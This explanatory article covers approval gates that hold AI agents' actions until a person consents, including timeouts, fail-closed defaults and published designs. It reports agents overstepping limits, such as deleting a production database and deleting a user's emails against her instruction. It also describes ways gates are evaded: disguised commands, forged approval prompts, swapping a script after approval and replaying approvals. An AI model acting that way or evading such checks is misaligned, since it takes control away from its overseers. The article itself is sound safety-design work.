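# Requiring explicit human consent before an AI system acts: approval gates, timeouts and safe defaults

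## What it means to require consent before an AI acts

Some AI systems must get a person's explicit approval before taking a consequential step. The usual way to enforce this is an approval gate, a mechanism outside the AI model that holds a proposed action until an authorised person approves it. Gates became a practical matter once companies connected language models to tools that let them delete files or change a running service. Engineers who worked on remote-controlled undersea vehicles in the 1970s, and later on cockpits and air traffic control, were already asking how much a machine should do before a person agrees, and what should happen if the person doesn't respond.

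A small example shows most of the difficulty of requiring consent. At 2 a.m., an AI agent is clearing waste from a company's cloud account. It finds a storage volume (a rented virtual hard disk) that is not attached to a running machine and shows no sign of recent use. The agent classifies it as unused and issues a command to delete it. The volume's owner is asleep and will not look at a phone until 10. The volume may well be rubbish, but it may also hold the only copy of records that the finance team opens once a year, which would also explain the lack of recent use.

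In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a company that sells a coding platform, deleted a production database (the live database a service depends on) during a development task. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, attribute the deletion to an overly broad configuration, which gave the agent write access to live resources that the task did not need.

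### Where the gate sits

An AI agent of this sort is a program that connects a language model to tools and runs it through a task in many steps. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured instruction such as "delete volume" with the volume's identifier filled in. The surrounding software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and autonomy scales, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The scales it collects differ mainly in the role they give the person.

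The approval gate intercepts the tool call before it is executed, while the deletion exists only as text. It sends the owner an approval request, which is a message that describes the one held action and offers a choice of yes or no. After some further checks, the gate releases or discards the call according to the answer.

It matters a good deal that the gate is outside the model. If a company instead writes "always ask before deleting anything" into the agent's instructions, the model that produced the deletion command also has to interpret and follow that instruction, and an attacker who has manipulated the model has manipulated the safeguard too. Wang and colleagues think such written policies are worth about as much as a promise of good behaviour from the agent. A gate does not depend on the model's cooperation. Without the owner's approval, the call never reaches the storage service,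 as long as the agent has no other route to it, such as a password stored in a file.

Approval gates are now common. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 had runtime approval, meaning approval of individual actions as they come up. Sixteen let users configure the agent's scope, meaning the folders, services and networks it can reach, and 14 let users write policies about what the agent may do. Given these totals, most of the products must combine at least two of the controls. The controls do different jobs. If the agent's scope had excluded deletion, the question at 2 a.m. would never have come up. A gate is for actions that the agent may sometimes take, when somebody has to judge the particular case.

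### Approving, vetoing and stopping

People use "human in the loop" loosely for arrangements that can have very different results. Suppose an agent is about to delete a volume while its owner is asleep. An approval gate keeps the volume in place until the owner says yes. A veto window gives a person a limited time to stop an action that will otherwise go ahead. If a message sent at 2 a.m. says the volume will be deleted at 3 unless someone objects, an owner who reads it at 10 has missed the chance to object. A stop control halts the whole agent while it is running, but it helps only if somebody is watching closely enough to use it before the deletion runs.

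| Arrangement | What someone must do to save the volume | The volume at 10 a.m. if nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Nothing | Intact |
| Veto window | Object before the window closes | Deleted |
| Stop control | Notice the command and halt the agent in time | Deleted |

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) similarly distinguishes approving an agent's actions from stopping the agent. At the fourth of its five levels, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults about consequential actions, failures and high-risk states. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The framework leaves open what happens after someone presses the switch. This matters because an agent halted partway through deleting volumes can leave programs still trying to access the ones it has deleted.

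The vocabulary of the field blurs approval and veto. Wang and colleagues describe users of runtime approval as "retaining a veto over high-stakes actions", and for a person at the keyboard the two are nearly equivalent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) formalizes this near-equivalence for a person who works with a weapon system. In the model, Y is the system's classification of an object, X is the person's choice to engage or abort, and Z is the outcome. The model allows for two types of human control. The person has the final word in both, and they differ only in whether the person must respond actively to carry out the choice or can stay passive.

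That works as long as X has a value. When the owner is asleep, X has no value, and the outcome depends on which type of control the builder picked. A missing X has the same effect as "abort" if the action needs the owner's approval, and the same effect as "engage" if the action goes ahead unless the owner objects.

"Override" can mean taking over from a running system, as a driver does by braking against the cruise control, or lifting a block for a single action. Approval gates use the second meaning. A conditional override is an explicit human acknowledgement that lifts a standing block for one specified action; without it, the block holds. Suppose the company forbids its agents to delete any storage. At 10 the owner reads the request and confirms that this volume can be deleted, and the agent deletes it. If the agent proposes deleting another volume five minutes later, the block still applies.

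Aircraft designers have built both hard and soft blocks. *Flight to the Future* (1997), a National Research Council study of human factors in air traffic control, contrasts the Airbus 320 with the MD-11 and the Boeing 777. The Airbus crew could override the flight envelope protection, which keeps the aircraft within safe limits, only by turning off certain flight control computers. The other two aircraft had "soft" limits that the crew could override. With a hard block, the operator must either obey or disable a whole layer of protection, while a conditional override lets the operator make an exception for a single action.

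### The 1978 levels of automation

A standard reference for the distinction between approving and vetoing in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). It reviewed how operators remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed what became known as the levels of automation. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book on the field, Sheridan and Verplank wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

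The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a complete set of alternatives, narrows them down to a few, or suggests one. The next two levels are the ones that concern consent. In Sheridan's wording of 1987, which the National Research Council reprints, they run:

- **Level 5:** the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves".
- **Level 6:** the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

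Level 6 is the highest level at which a person can still prevent the action, because from level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports to the human afterwards, at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 it reports only if its own program determines that it should. Level 10 leaves the human out altogether.

At level 5, the automation acts only after a person approves, which human-factors researchers call management by consent. Level 6 is a form of management by exception, in which the automation acts unless a person intervenes. Management by exception is demanding even for alert people. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied it with working controllers, pilots and dispatchers, whom they prepared on the rules of a future air traffic system. Aircraft in that system would choose more of their own flight paths, and the controller would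 manage exceptions. The title refers to the controller's dilemma over whether to step in at all. With an approval request, the controller would have been asked that question directly.

Critics of the 1978 scale complained that it gave designers no guidance on how to use it, though its inventors had never meant it to. More fundamentally, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it has only one dimension, so every gain in automation looks like a loss of human control. The paper argues for separate scales for the two, so that a system can score high on both. It also cites a refinement from 2000, co-written by Sheridan, that splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and executing it.

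The storage agent supports the critics' point. It gathers the evidence, interprets it and decides to delete on its own, and the gate restricts only the last stage. Level 5 therefore describes the deletion fairly well but the agent as a whole poorly. This is also why *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* can place the approver at level 4 of 5, close to the autonomous end, although approval lies in the middle of the older scale. An agent that consults its user only about consequential actions may do nearly everything else alone. The level can also vary with the job. The National Research Council supposes that most people would accept level 7 or higher in a washing machine but would want a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all.

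### When nobody answers

Level 5 covers approval and, by implication, refusal, but it sets no time limit for an answer, which matters when a request arrives at 2 a.m. A working gate often needs a limit because a held action can hold up the rest of the agent's task, and an approval that arrives days late may apply to a volume that somebody has since started to use. The timeout default is what the system does when the time for an answer runs out.

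A gate fails closed if it blocks the action when no answer comes, and fails open if it lets the action proceed. These terms apply whether the owner is asleep or the message service is down, since the gate receives no answer in either case. In the example, the volume is still in place at 10 if the gate fails closed. If it fails open, the volume is gone and the owner has a record of its deletion. A gate that fails open on a timeout is a veto window, whatever the vendor calls it, because not answering by the deadline has the same effect as approving. A product description may use the word "approval" for either kind of gate, so anyone who wants level 5 also has to check the timeout setting.

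When a gate blocks an action, the system also needs a safe state to wait in, meaning a condition, chosen in advance, in which it can remain without causing further harm. For the unused volume, this is easy to find. The volume stays intact and the agent continues with work that does not touch it, while the owner pays a few more hours' rent. A safe state would be harder to find if the volume belonged to a live database that was filling up and the agent had proposed to enlarge it. A gate that failed closed might then leave the database to crash before the owner woke. Failing closed is often safe, but the builder has to check that it is.

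Blocking is attractive in the original case because deletion may be irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects at an acceptable cost. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which deals with agents in regulated settings, distinguishes irreversibility from consent. Requiring human approval is a design decision, while the possibility of reversing an action depends on what the tool does and what a rollback costs in practice. If the owner approves the deletion at 10 and turns out to be wrong, the approval does not bring back the finance team's records. If the storage service keeps deleted volumes recoverable for a while, the same command is much less dangerous, with or without a gate.

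Not every proposed action has to go to a person. A standing rule, set in advance, allows all actions of a given kind, blocks them or refers them to a person. For example, the company might let the agent delete any volume labeled "temporary" and refer other deletions to the volumes' owners. An automated reviewer is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. It can run at any hour, but it has no information about the finance team's habits unless somebody has written them down. Much of the appeal of both methods is that they reduce approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person answers many approval requests. Even Wang and colleagues, who hold that human participation is indispensable, describe users as caught between that fatigue and agents that nobody controls.

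Designers who agree on these terms can still disagree about what the agent should do while the owner is asleep. Some would treat silence as refusal and keep the volume until the owner explicitly approves its deletion. Others would have the agent give notice and then go ahead unless someone objects, because most of what it proposes is sound and waiting for people has drawbacks too. Still others think the owner should seldom get such a request, because standing rules and automated reviewers can settle most cases, leaving only a few for people.

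## The case for explicit consent, with silence counted as refusal

Much of the case for counting silence as refusal is about timing. If the sleeping owner's silence counts as refusal, the volume stays intact until somebody has decided whether to delete it. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, specifies software that checks an agent's actions before they run. Errico argues that tools built to detect events after they happen suit agents badly, because an agent can wipe a database or email out customer records within seconds, and detection can't undo either. If the volume is already gone by 10 a.m., the owner's view of the deletion can no longer save it and can only go into an incident report.

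The rule also establishes who is responsible for the deletion. Errico requires a signed receipt for every action, and if a person approved the action, the receipt records who they were, what they decided and when. A log of what the agent did is a poor substitute because, as Fatmi (2026) points out in *Faramesh*, a design for a similar checkpoint, it looks the same whether a policy permitted the action, it went through because a policy was missing, a person approved it or the enforcement failed.

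Accountants have a much older version of the idea, called separation of duties, under which no single party may both propose and approve a sensitive operation. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to AI agents. If silence counted as approval, the agent's proposal would be enough to delete the volume whenever the owner was away, making the agent both proposer and approver.

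Silence is also weak evidence of what the owner wants. The owner may be asleep, may never have received the message, or may have read it and gone to ask the finance team, and none of these is a decision to delete. Keeping the volume by mistake costs a few hours' rent, but deleting it may destroy the only copy of the records. The argument depends on people looking at requests properly before approving them, which they don't always do.

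### Why the model cannot be its own gate

In February 2026 an AI agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, whom Fortune (2026) describes as Meta's director of "superintelligence alignment and safety research". She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. The agent trashed and archived hundreds of messages anyway. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her instant messages ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes.

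Yue said her instruction was lost during compaction, in which the software replaces older conversation with a summary so that the rest fits within the model's limit. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the summary left out the instruction. This is her own reading of the incident, and the agent's reply conflicted with it. When she asked whether it remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question had just repeated the rule, and a model's later text about its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused that behaviour.

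A gate that fails closed would have left the emails where they were when she couldn't get through from her phone, whether the model had lost the instruction or ignored it.

The agent proposed to fix this by writing the rule into its memory file as a "hard rule", which would only give the model one more piece of text to read and follow. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a more robust approach. A harness is the program around a language model that runs its tool calls and decides what it may do without asking. Joshi catalogues 30 decisions that go into building one, and recommends that the harness reload its rules from their source after compaction, when earlier context is summarized. That would have kept Yue's instruction in front of the model if the harness had stored it as a rule, but the model would still have had to obey it. Joshi protects saved permissions more strongly,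 by having the harness write them only to a file that the model cannot change in any mode.

Jing tested written instructions more systematically. Three models from different families received the same system prompt, which required explicit approval before any dangerous action, and each judged 150 cases five times. By Jing's count, they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. But Jing counts a request for approval as an execution, on the assumption that an agent working alone would grant its own request, so a model that asked for approval as the prompt required is counted as having failed. The inconsistency of the models' answers is better evidence against relying on a prompt. Even at temperature 0, which should make output most repeatable, repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

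To enforce consent in code, the executor, which is the component that carries out actions, rejects any call without proof of authorisation. Fatmi tried to bypass such an executor by calling the tool directly, and all 10,000 attempts failed. This was Fatmi's own test, run on a single workstation with an executor built to check for the proof. Real agents often have ways to act that avoid such a check. Errico notes that a gate placed on the network between an agent and its tools does not cover shell commands or direct database connections that bypass it.

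A gate can hold only the commands it recognises, so it needs firm limits on everything else. Jing's benchmark included 117 working attempts to disguise a forbidden command, for example by writing a file path in an unusual form. The full design with its policy gate let 30.8% of them through. When Jing added an operating-system sandbox, which restricts what a program can touch however it phrases the command, the rate fell to 7.7%. The sandbox blocked deletions outside the agent's workspace on the same disk volume, but it allowed a deletion on another volume without any warning.

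### From proposal to log entry

An approval gate is a small state machine, a program that gives each request exactly one status at a time and allows only certain changes of status. When the agent requests the deletion at 2 a.m., the gate first freezes the request by saving a copy of the tool's name, the arguments and the agent's identity. It then checks this copy against the company's standing rules.

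If the policy calls for a person, the gate stores the request with a deadline, shows it to the owner and marks it as held. The owner can approve or refuse it, the deadline can pass, or somebody can withdraw it by stopping the agent. After an approval, the gate checks the conditions again, marks the approval as used and only then runs the deletion. In outline:

```
propose(call):
    action = freeze(call)              # tool, arguments, files, identity
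    verdict = policy(action, current_state())
    if verdict == ALLOW: run(action)
    if verdict == DENY:  tell_agent("blocked by a rule; not performed")
    if verdict == ASK:
        r = store(action, hash(action), HELD, deadline = now + wait_limit)
        show(r, approvers)

answer(r, person, choice):             # choice: APPROVED or REFUSED
    if person not in approvers or now > r.deadline: reject_answer()
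    else if not change(r, HELD, choice):            reject_answer()
    else if choice == REFUSED: tell_agent("refused by a person; not performed")
    else:
        r.valid_until = now + validity
        release(r)

release(r):
    if now > r.valid_until or hash(r.action) != r.hash
       or policy(r.action, current_state()) == DENY:
        change(r, APPROVED, VOID)
        tell_agent("approval no longer valid; not performed")
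    else if change(r, APPROVED, USED):
        log(r, run(r.action))

when the deadline passes:
    if change(r, HELD, EXPIRED):   tell_agent("no answer; not performed")
when someone stops the agent:
    if change(r, HELD, WITHDRAWN): tell_agent("withdrawn; nobody refused")
```

Most of the safety depends on the function `change`. It moves a request from one status to another only if the request still has the first status, does this in a single indivisible step, and writes a log entry each time. If the owner taps "approve" just as the deadline passes, both events try to move the request out of the held status, but only one can succeed. If both could succeed, the agent might receive a message that nobody answered while the executor was already deleting the volume.

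The gate should take what it shows the owner from the frozen copy. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval prompts, so people approved a different action from the one they saw. An honest agent can also mislead the owner, because a model can attach a reassuring description to a dangerous command. Joshi's harness therefore puts its own warning above the model's description. Joshi also recommends showing hidden characters as visible codes, because some can disguise a command on screen.

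An approval log needs its own safeguards against losing records. In Jing's first version, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message when two programs wrote to the log at once, and 31.32% disappeared with eight programs. A file lock eliminated the loss in the tests but made writing take about four and a half times as long. An approval log with such gaps looks complete from the outside but can't support much accountability.

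### What the safeguards prevent

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and it changes if even one character of the data changes. The gate computes one hash when it freezes the action and another just before running it, and voids the approval if the two differ. This prevents an agent from getting approval for a harmless action and then substituting another.

A hash of an approved action can easily miss the code that the action runs. Jing's first implementation hashed the described action but not the script it would run, so anyone who could edit the script after approval could change what the action did. In an end-to-end test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. After Jing made both the gate and the executor check the script's actual bytes, none of the seven ran. On a wider set of tampering cases, the share blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%. Joshi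 reports a similar unresolved gap, in which a trusted configuration's hash may omit the scripts that the configuration names.

A plain hash also treats the same email command as two different actions if an agent writes it twice with the fields in a different order. Fatmi first converts every action to a standard form, so that both versions produce the same fingerprint. For commands that leave the sandbox, by contrast, Joshi's lasting permissions cover only the byte-identical command, so people get asked again over trivial differences.

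Each approval should work only once, so that it can't be replayed. An approval to enlarge a disk by 100 gigabytes should enlarge it once, even if the network drops the confirmation and the agent sends the command again. One of Jing's versions accepted old approvals again and blocked only 77.8% of replay attempts. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100%. In Jing's design, the executor itself records the use, so a failure in later bookkeeping can't make the approval valid again. Fatmi sent a million duplicate requests from 64 parallel workers, and no action ran twice. However, Fatmi's design identifies an action only by its hash, so a second, legitimate payment of the same amount to the same supplier looks like a duplicate unless a policy permits repetition. Giving each request its own number, which Joshi recommends for matching answers to requests, would distinguish the two payments.

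"Expiry" can mean how long the gate waits for an answer or how long an approval remains valid once given. The second limit matters if the executor is busy or offline. Without it, the system could delete the volume on Friday using an approval the owner gave on Monday. Fatmi lets an approval carry a validity window, after which the system must evaluate the action again, and lets an operator revoke an unused approval.

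Rechecking can catch changes during the wait that a hash of the command cannot detect. The command to delete the volume may be the same at 10 a.m. as it was at 2 a.m., even though a colleague attached the volume to a running server at 9. A recheck that looks only at the agent's permissions will still pass, because those haven't changed, so the builder has to include the volume's current use among the conditions.

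A related problem is that an owner who wakes at 10 may approve a request that expired at 3. If the gate tracks only "the current request", that tap may approve a different request, possibly one the owner has never seen. Joshi gives each request its own number and rejects answers to requests that are unknown or already settled. The gate should then notify the owner that the approval did not count, or they will assume that the volume is gone.

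Finally, the agent should be told when a request went unanswered, so that it doesn't mistake silence for an explicit refusal. If the owner refuses, the agent should drop the plan. If the owner was only away, it can leave the volume alone, carry on with other work and perhaps ask again in the morning. Joshi wants every refusal message to name its source and state that the action did not run, since a bare "denied" invites retries and workarounds. During a restart, a program that is shutting down may answer its open requests with "cancel", which the model can mistake for a human refusal. Joshi leaves open whether models will retry a refused action in another form even when the message is well worded, which is one more reason to keep the block itself in code.

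### Four published designs

Four designs from 2026 combine these ideas. All of them allow silence to be treated as refusal, but they differ in how strictly they require this and in how they handle approval.

| Design | When nobody answers in time | What a yes does |
|---|---|---|
| AARM (Errico) | Denial, recommended for approvals and mandatory as the default for deferred actions | Ends the block on the action |
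| Faramesh (Fatmi) | Denial under a general rule for timeouts | Updates the system's state and triggers a new evaluation |
| Separation of duties (Jing) | Denial, attributed to no individual | Creates a single-use credential for the exact bytes |
| Right to History (Zhang) | Same as a rejection, if the builder sets a timeout | Sends the action through all the checks again |

Errico separates two reasons for holding an action. In a "step-up", the policy requires a person's approval. In a deferral, the system lacks the context to decide, as when an agent starts changing passwords outside the usual maintenance hours, and more information may settle the matter without a person. For deferrals, Errico makes denial on timeout the mandatory default and forbids letting the action through. For step-ups, the specification only recommends denial, which is odd because the policy already requires a person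 in these cases. Another clause requires execution to block until an approval decision arrives, which on a strict reading rules out running the action when no one responds. But because denial is only recommended, a vendor could still try to sell a veto window as an approval gate.

In Fatmi's design, the owner's approval is added to the system's state, and the same function that deferred the deletion evaluates it again. If somebody has tightened the policy overnight, the deletion stays blocked despite the approval. Fatmi lists the expiry of a timeout among the ways to resolve a deferred action but doesn't state there whether the action is then allowed or denied. Under the design's general rule, the system denies an action if a failure, a missing policy or a timeout prevents it from reaching a decision.

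Jing is the most explicit about silence. An action can be allowed, denied or referred to a person, and if the person doesn't reply within a fixed time, the system records the request as denied without attributing the denial to anyone, so the log doesn't show silence as the owner's refusal. An explicit override can still let the action go ahead, so the denial is a standing block that a conditional override can lift. Jing's benchmark gives little evidence about the value of the human decision itself. As in the test of written instructions, the headline figures count an action sent for approval as executed, so the fall in successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% comes from the rules and the sandbox. The system also didn't always fail closed as specified. It did so in 87.5% of cases when Jing deliberately broke parts of it, for instance by corrupting the policy file.

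*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) starts from a different concern, that people are entitled to a complete and verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's software can hold an action until the owner approves it. It then submits the action again from the beginning, because the agent's permissions may have changed in the meantime, and marks it so that the same rule does not hold it twice. Each agent has a budget, and a rejected request uses 20% of what the action would have used, which should discourage the agent from flooding the owner with requests. A timeout carries the same penalty, however, so an agent also loses budget when its owner is asleep and doesn't respond.

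A more serious difficulty with treating Zhang's system as a gate is that its central component validates and records actions but does not carry them out. The agent runs a command and then submits the result, so a hold at that point delays the entry in the record, and the volume may already be gone. To protect the volume, the design would need a separate executor that waits for approval before running the command.

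### How long the gate should wait

Joshi sets out three rules for a request that nobody has answered. The harness can deny the request after a fixed time, which keeps the work from stalling but, in Joshi's view, makes the decision for the person. It can wait indefinitely, which leaves the decision to the person but can stall the agent's task. Or it can wait indefinitely and send one reminder after a delay.

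Waiting indefinitely for an answer seems to be common. Joshi tested ten other harnesses by hand and could see how five of them handle an unanswered request, and four of those five wait without limit. Joshi treats these counts as recollection, and the notes behind them give no versions or dates, so they are at best a hint about current practice. Joshi's own harness also never answers a request automatically while it is running.

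Joshi and Jing agree on the central point, because the volume survives under all three rules. They disagree about whether closing a request amounts to speaking for the owner. It does if the log then shows a refusal. If the request has a separate "expired" status, the gate can close it and accurately record that nobody decided. A deadline also stops an old request from sitting on a phone until somebody approves it without remembering what it was about. A deadline with its own status therefore looks better than either of Joshi's unlimited waits, provided the agent can ask again.

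Joshi has a separate rule for unattended work. When a schedule starts the agent, there may be nobody to answer a request for approval, and the request would wait forever. The harness therefore immediately refuses any action that would need approval and sends the model a message that nobody is there. Under this rule, the harness would refuse the storage agent's request at 2 a.m., and the agent would leave the volume alone. The drawback is that the owner would have no request to approve at 10, unless the agent listed the volume in a report. Joshi accepts that people will have to redesign their automations to run without needing approval.

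### When waiting holds up the work

An agent that waits from 2 until 10 has lost eight hours on that step, and such delays add up for a team that runs many agents. The published tests don't show how much time is lost this way. Zhang measures how fast the approval mechanism runs but not how long a person takes to decide. Jing reports that the deployed system blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks, but counts a request for approval as executed, so a task that waited all night would not appear in that figure.

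Much of the delay is avoidable if the agent keeps working while an action is held. Errico recommends that actions wait only if they need the held action's output. The storage agent can keep examining other volumes and postpone only the report on how much space the deletion freed. Zhang's system also lets an agent submit other actions during a hold. To contain the backlog, Errico requires a limit on deferred actions in a session, after which the system denies new ones.

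Errico's test for dependence is somewhat narrow. Suppose the company has reached its storage quota and the agent plans to delete the old volume and then create a new one. Creating the new volume uses no output from the deletion, so the test counts it as independent, but it will fail until the deletion has run. To plan around a held action, the agent or the builder needs some knowledge of side effects.

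A reminder helps an owner who has overlooked the request but does little for one who is asleep, so the company can name a second approver, such as a colleague on night duty. Errico's specification sends requests to "configured approvers", which could include this colleague, but it lists chains of delegation among the problems for future research. The colleague can answer at 2 a.m., and the receipt will show their name. If they know nothing about the finance team's yearly records, they should leave the request for the owner. Another agent makes a poor second approver because agents can defeat separation of duties by passing approvals through one another, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing.

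The agent need not keep running overnight if the system saves the deferred action. Fatmi suggests storing the action as a suspended record, together with its hash, so that the system can evaluate it again without rerunning the agent's reasoning. When the owner approves at 10, the gate loads the record, checks that the volume is still unused and deletes it. This works only if the request survives a restart of the system, and Joshi leaves open whether it should. If it does not survive, the gate should mark it as expired and let the agent propose the deletion again. The owner then has to review the same request again, but the system never deletes the volume without an answer.

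## The case for going ahead unless someone objects

When the storage agent's owner approves the deletion at 10 a.m., the approval gate has delayed it by eight hours, and if the volume really was rubbish, the gate has prevented no harm. People who favour veto windows think most requests end this way. OpenAI published an illustrative snapshot of its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no permission. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval, but an automated reviewer handled them instead and approved 713.

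If a person had taken 10 minutes to answer each of those 720 requests, the agents would have waited 120 hours in total for seven refusals, or about 17 hours per refusal. The 10 minutes is an assumption, and a model gave the 713 approvals, so they don't establish what the users wanted. But even if the model missed ten bad actions for every one it caught, nearly nine in ten requests would still have been right to approve.

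Waiting also adds up within a single job. If an agent makes 18 requests one after another and waits 10 minutes for each answer, it loses three hours. If one request arrives at 2 a.m. and waits until 10 a.m., the total rises to 10 hours and 50 minutes. A five-minute veto window would limit the total to 90 minutes, even if no one was awake. The delay is smaller if the agent has other work to do in the meantime, or if a person answers several requests in one sitting.

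A veto window saves the agent more time than it saves the owner, though. To find the one proposal worth stopping, the owner has to read all 18 notices, just as they would have read 18 approval requests, so they save time only if they leave some unread.

### What a longer timeout does

The effect of the timeout's length depends on how the system treats silence. If silence means going ahead, a short timeout can remove the owner's veto in practice, and a longer one gives them more time to object. The only drawback of a longer timeout when silence means refusal is delay, and the owner has more time to approve an action they want.

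Suppose the owner checks their phone once an hour and answers any waiting requests. The agent makes 18 requests, one after another, each at a random point in the hour, and moves on as soon as it gets an answer or the timeout expires.

| Timeout | Requests the owner sees in time, on average | Average total waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1.5 of 18 | 1 hour 26 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 9 of 18 | 6 hours 45 minutes |
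| 60 minutes | 18 of 18 | 9 hours |

These figures are the same under both rules, which differ in how they treat requests the owner misses. With a five-minute timeout, the owner misses 16 or 17 of the 18. An approval gate that fails closed would then leave nearly all the work undone, while a veto window would let nearly all of it go ahead unchecked. With a 60-minute timeout, the owner answers every request, so both rules give the same result and the veto window saves no time.

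In this example, a veto window finishes more work than a gate with the same timeout only because it runs actions that nobody has looked at. That may be worthwhile when errors are rare and minor, and a break-even rule can make the comparison exact. But a company can't advertise both large time savings and a real chance to object unless its staff answer much faster than once an hour.

A long window can also create a backlog. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, documentation for a platform that runs agents on industrial data, warns that requests from several runs queue up if the timeout is longer than the interval between runs. An agent that runs every five minutes with a one-hour window could have 12 proposals open at once, some of them based on readings nearly an hour old.

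For unstaffed hours, HiveMQ suggests letting the agent continue after a short timeout, but only for actions where running without approval is acceptable. These hours are the worst time for a short timeout if anyone is supposed to object. HiveMQ also suggests notifying somebody on call or running the agent only during staffed hours.

### When pilots would let the automation act

Airline pilots faced similar choices long before language models. Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them about management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred management by consent, most often citing control as the reason. Their preferences shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, and when the task was not critical.

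This gives limited support to the veto window. It suggests that people who value control don't want to give explicit consent to everything, and that they care which task is involved. The window is fairly easy to justify when criticality is low, because a mistake does little damage. It is harder to justify when workload is high, because a busy pilot has good reason to want fewer questions but is also less likely to notice an automated action in time to stop it.

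The pilots' experience partly supports this. In the survey, 78.2% said automation had surprised them at some point, and many found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. The survey recorded preferences and recollections, so it can't show which arrangement led to fewer errors.

### Veto windows in current products

Jules, Google's coding agent, writes a plan before it writes any code. The user can question the plan, ask for changes or click to approve it. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, a user who navigates away doesn't have to "babysit" the agent, because a timer eventually approves the plan. The page doesn't say how long the timer runs, so a user who leaves to think about the plan can't tell how long they have.

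The design limits the damage a mistake can do. Jules clones the user's repository, the folder that holds a project's code, into a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's own. If the user doesn't object to a bad plan, the bad code is first written in this copy, and the user can still read it before merging it into the project. The user would have no such second chance if the same timer authorised the merge or a change to a live service.

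Google has also added a second agent that critiques and refines every plan that does not require human approval, as announced in *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (January 2026). Google reports 9.5% fewer task failures as a result, but does not give the underlying counts. The improvement suggests that a fair number of the plans that went ahead because nobody objected had faults that a review could catch. Users might have caught some of them too, though the figure doesn't show how many.

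HiveMQ offers a more explicit veto window, and one closer to physical equipment. Builders assign each action to one of three "lanes". In the autonomous lane, the default for all of a new agent's actions, the agent acts without asking. In the supervised lane it asks and then waits, by default for five minutes. If nobody objects, it proceeds as if a person had approved. HiveMQ recommends this lane for reversible actions such as adjusting an alarm threshold. In the controlled lane, meant for actions such as deleting records, the agent is supposed to act only after explicit approval.

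The settings make it easy to confuse these last two lanes. If neither an action nor its lane has a timeout rule, the agent uses the general default, which is to continue. HiveMQ therefore tells builders to set "reject" for controlled actions. If a builder picks the controlled lane but forgets that setting, the agent may delete the records after five minutes without a response.

The wording of a notice also matters. In HiveMQ's example of a supervised action, the operator receives a message that the agent has adjusted a threshold, with the question "Was this appropriate?" But the agent hasn't made the change yet and will wait five minutes before going ahead. An operator who reads the message as a request for feedback on something already done has little reason to reply within that time.

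### The Claude Code timer

In mid-2026 Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, proceed by default when a user didn't answer its questions, then reversed the default within days. The agent's AskUserQuestion tool pauses a task and offers the user a choice of answers. Before version 2.1.198, which Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026) dates to 1 July, the tool waited until somebody answered.

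nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026) gives the fullest chronology. It is an opinion piece that relies on the developer Olaf Alders's inspection of the program's code. ("AFK" means away from keyboard.) After 60 seconds without a response, the tool sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and that the model should proceed on its best judgment. The countdown appeared only for the last 20 seconds. If a user had answered part of a longer question before stepping away, the tool submitted the incomplete answer and the model guessed the rest.

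The article's title overstates what happened. Only the agent's questions expired. The timer did not affect plan approvals or the permission prompts shown before the agent uses a tool, so the approval gate stayed in place.

That distinction protected some users more than others. Many teams turn permission prompts off or approve certain commands in advance so they can leave the agent to work alone. Suppose a team has already approved the deploy command, and the agent asks whether to deploy to the test server or the live one. After 60 seconds without an answer, the model picks the live server, and no permission prompt appears. nocode.tech points out that the question was the only approval gate such a team had left.

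Anthropic had not announced the timer. None of the 30 change log entries for version 2.1.198 or the 24 for 2.1.199 mentioned it. On 2 July Aleksey Nogin reported the behaviour as issue 73125 on GitHub, where Anthropic tracks problems with the program. Within an hour a commenter had found an undocumented setting that controlled the timeout. The thread drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

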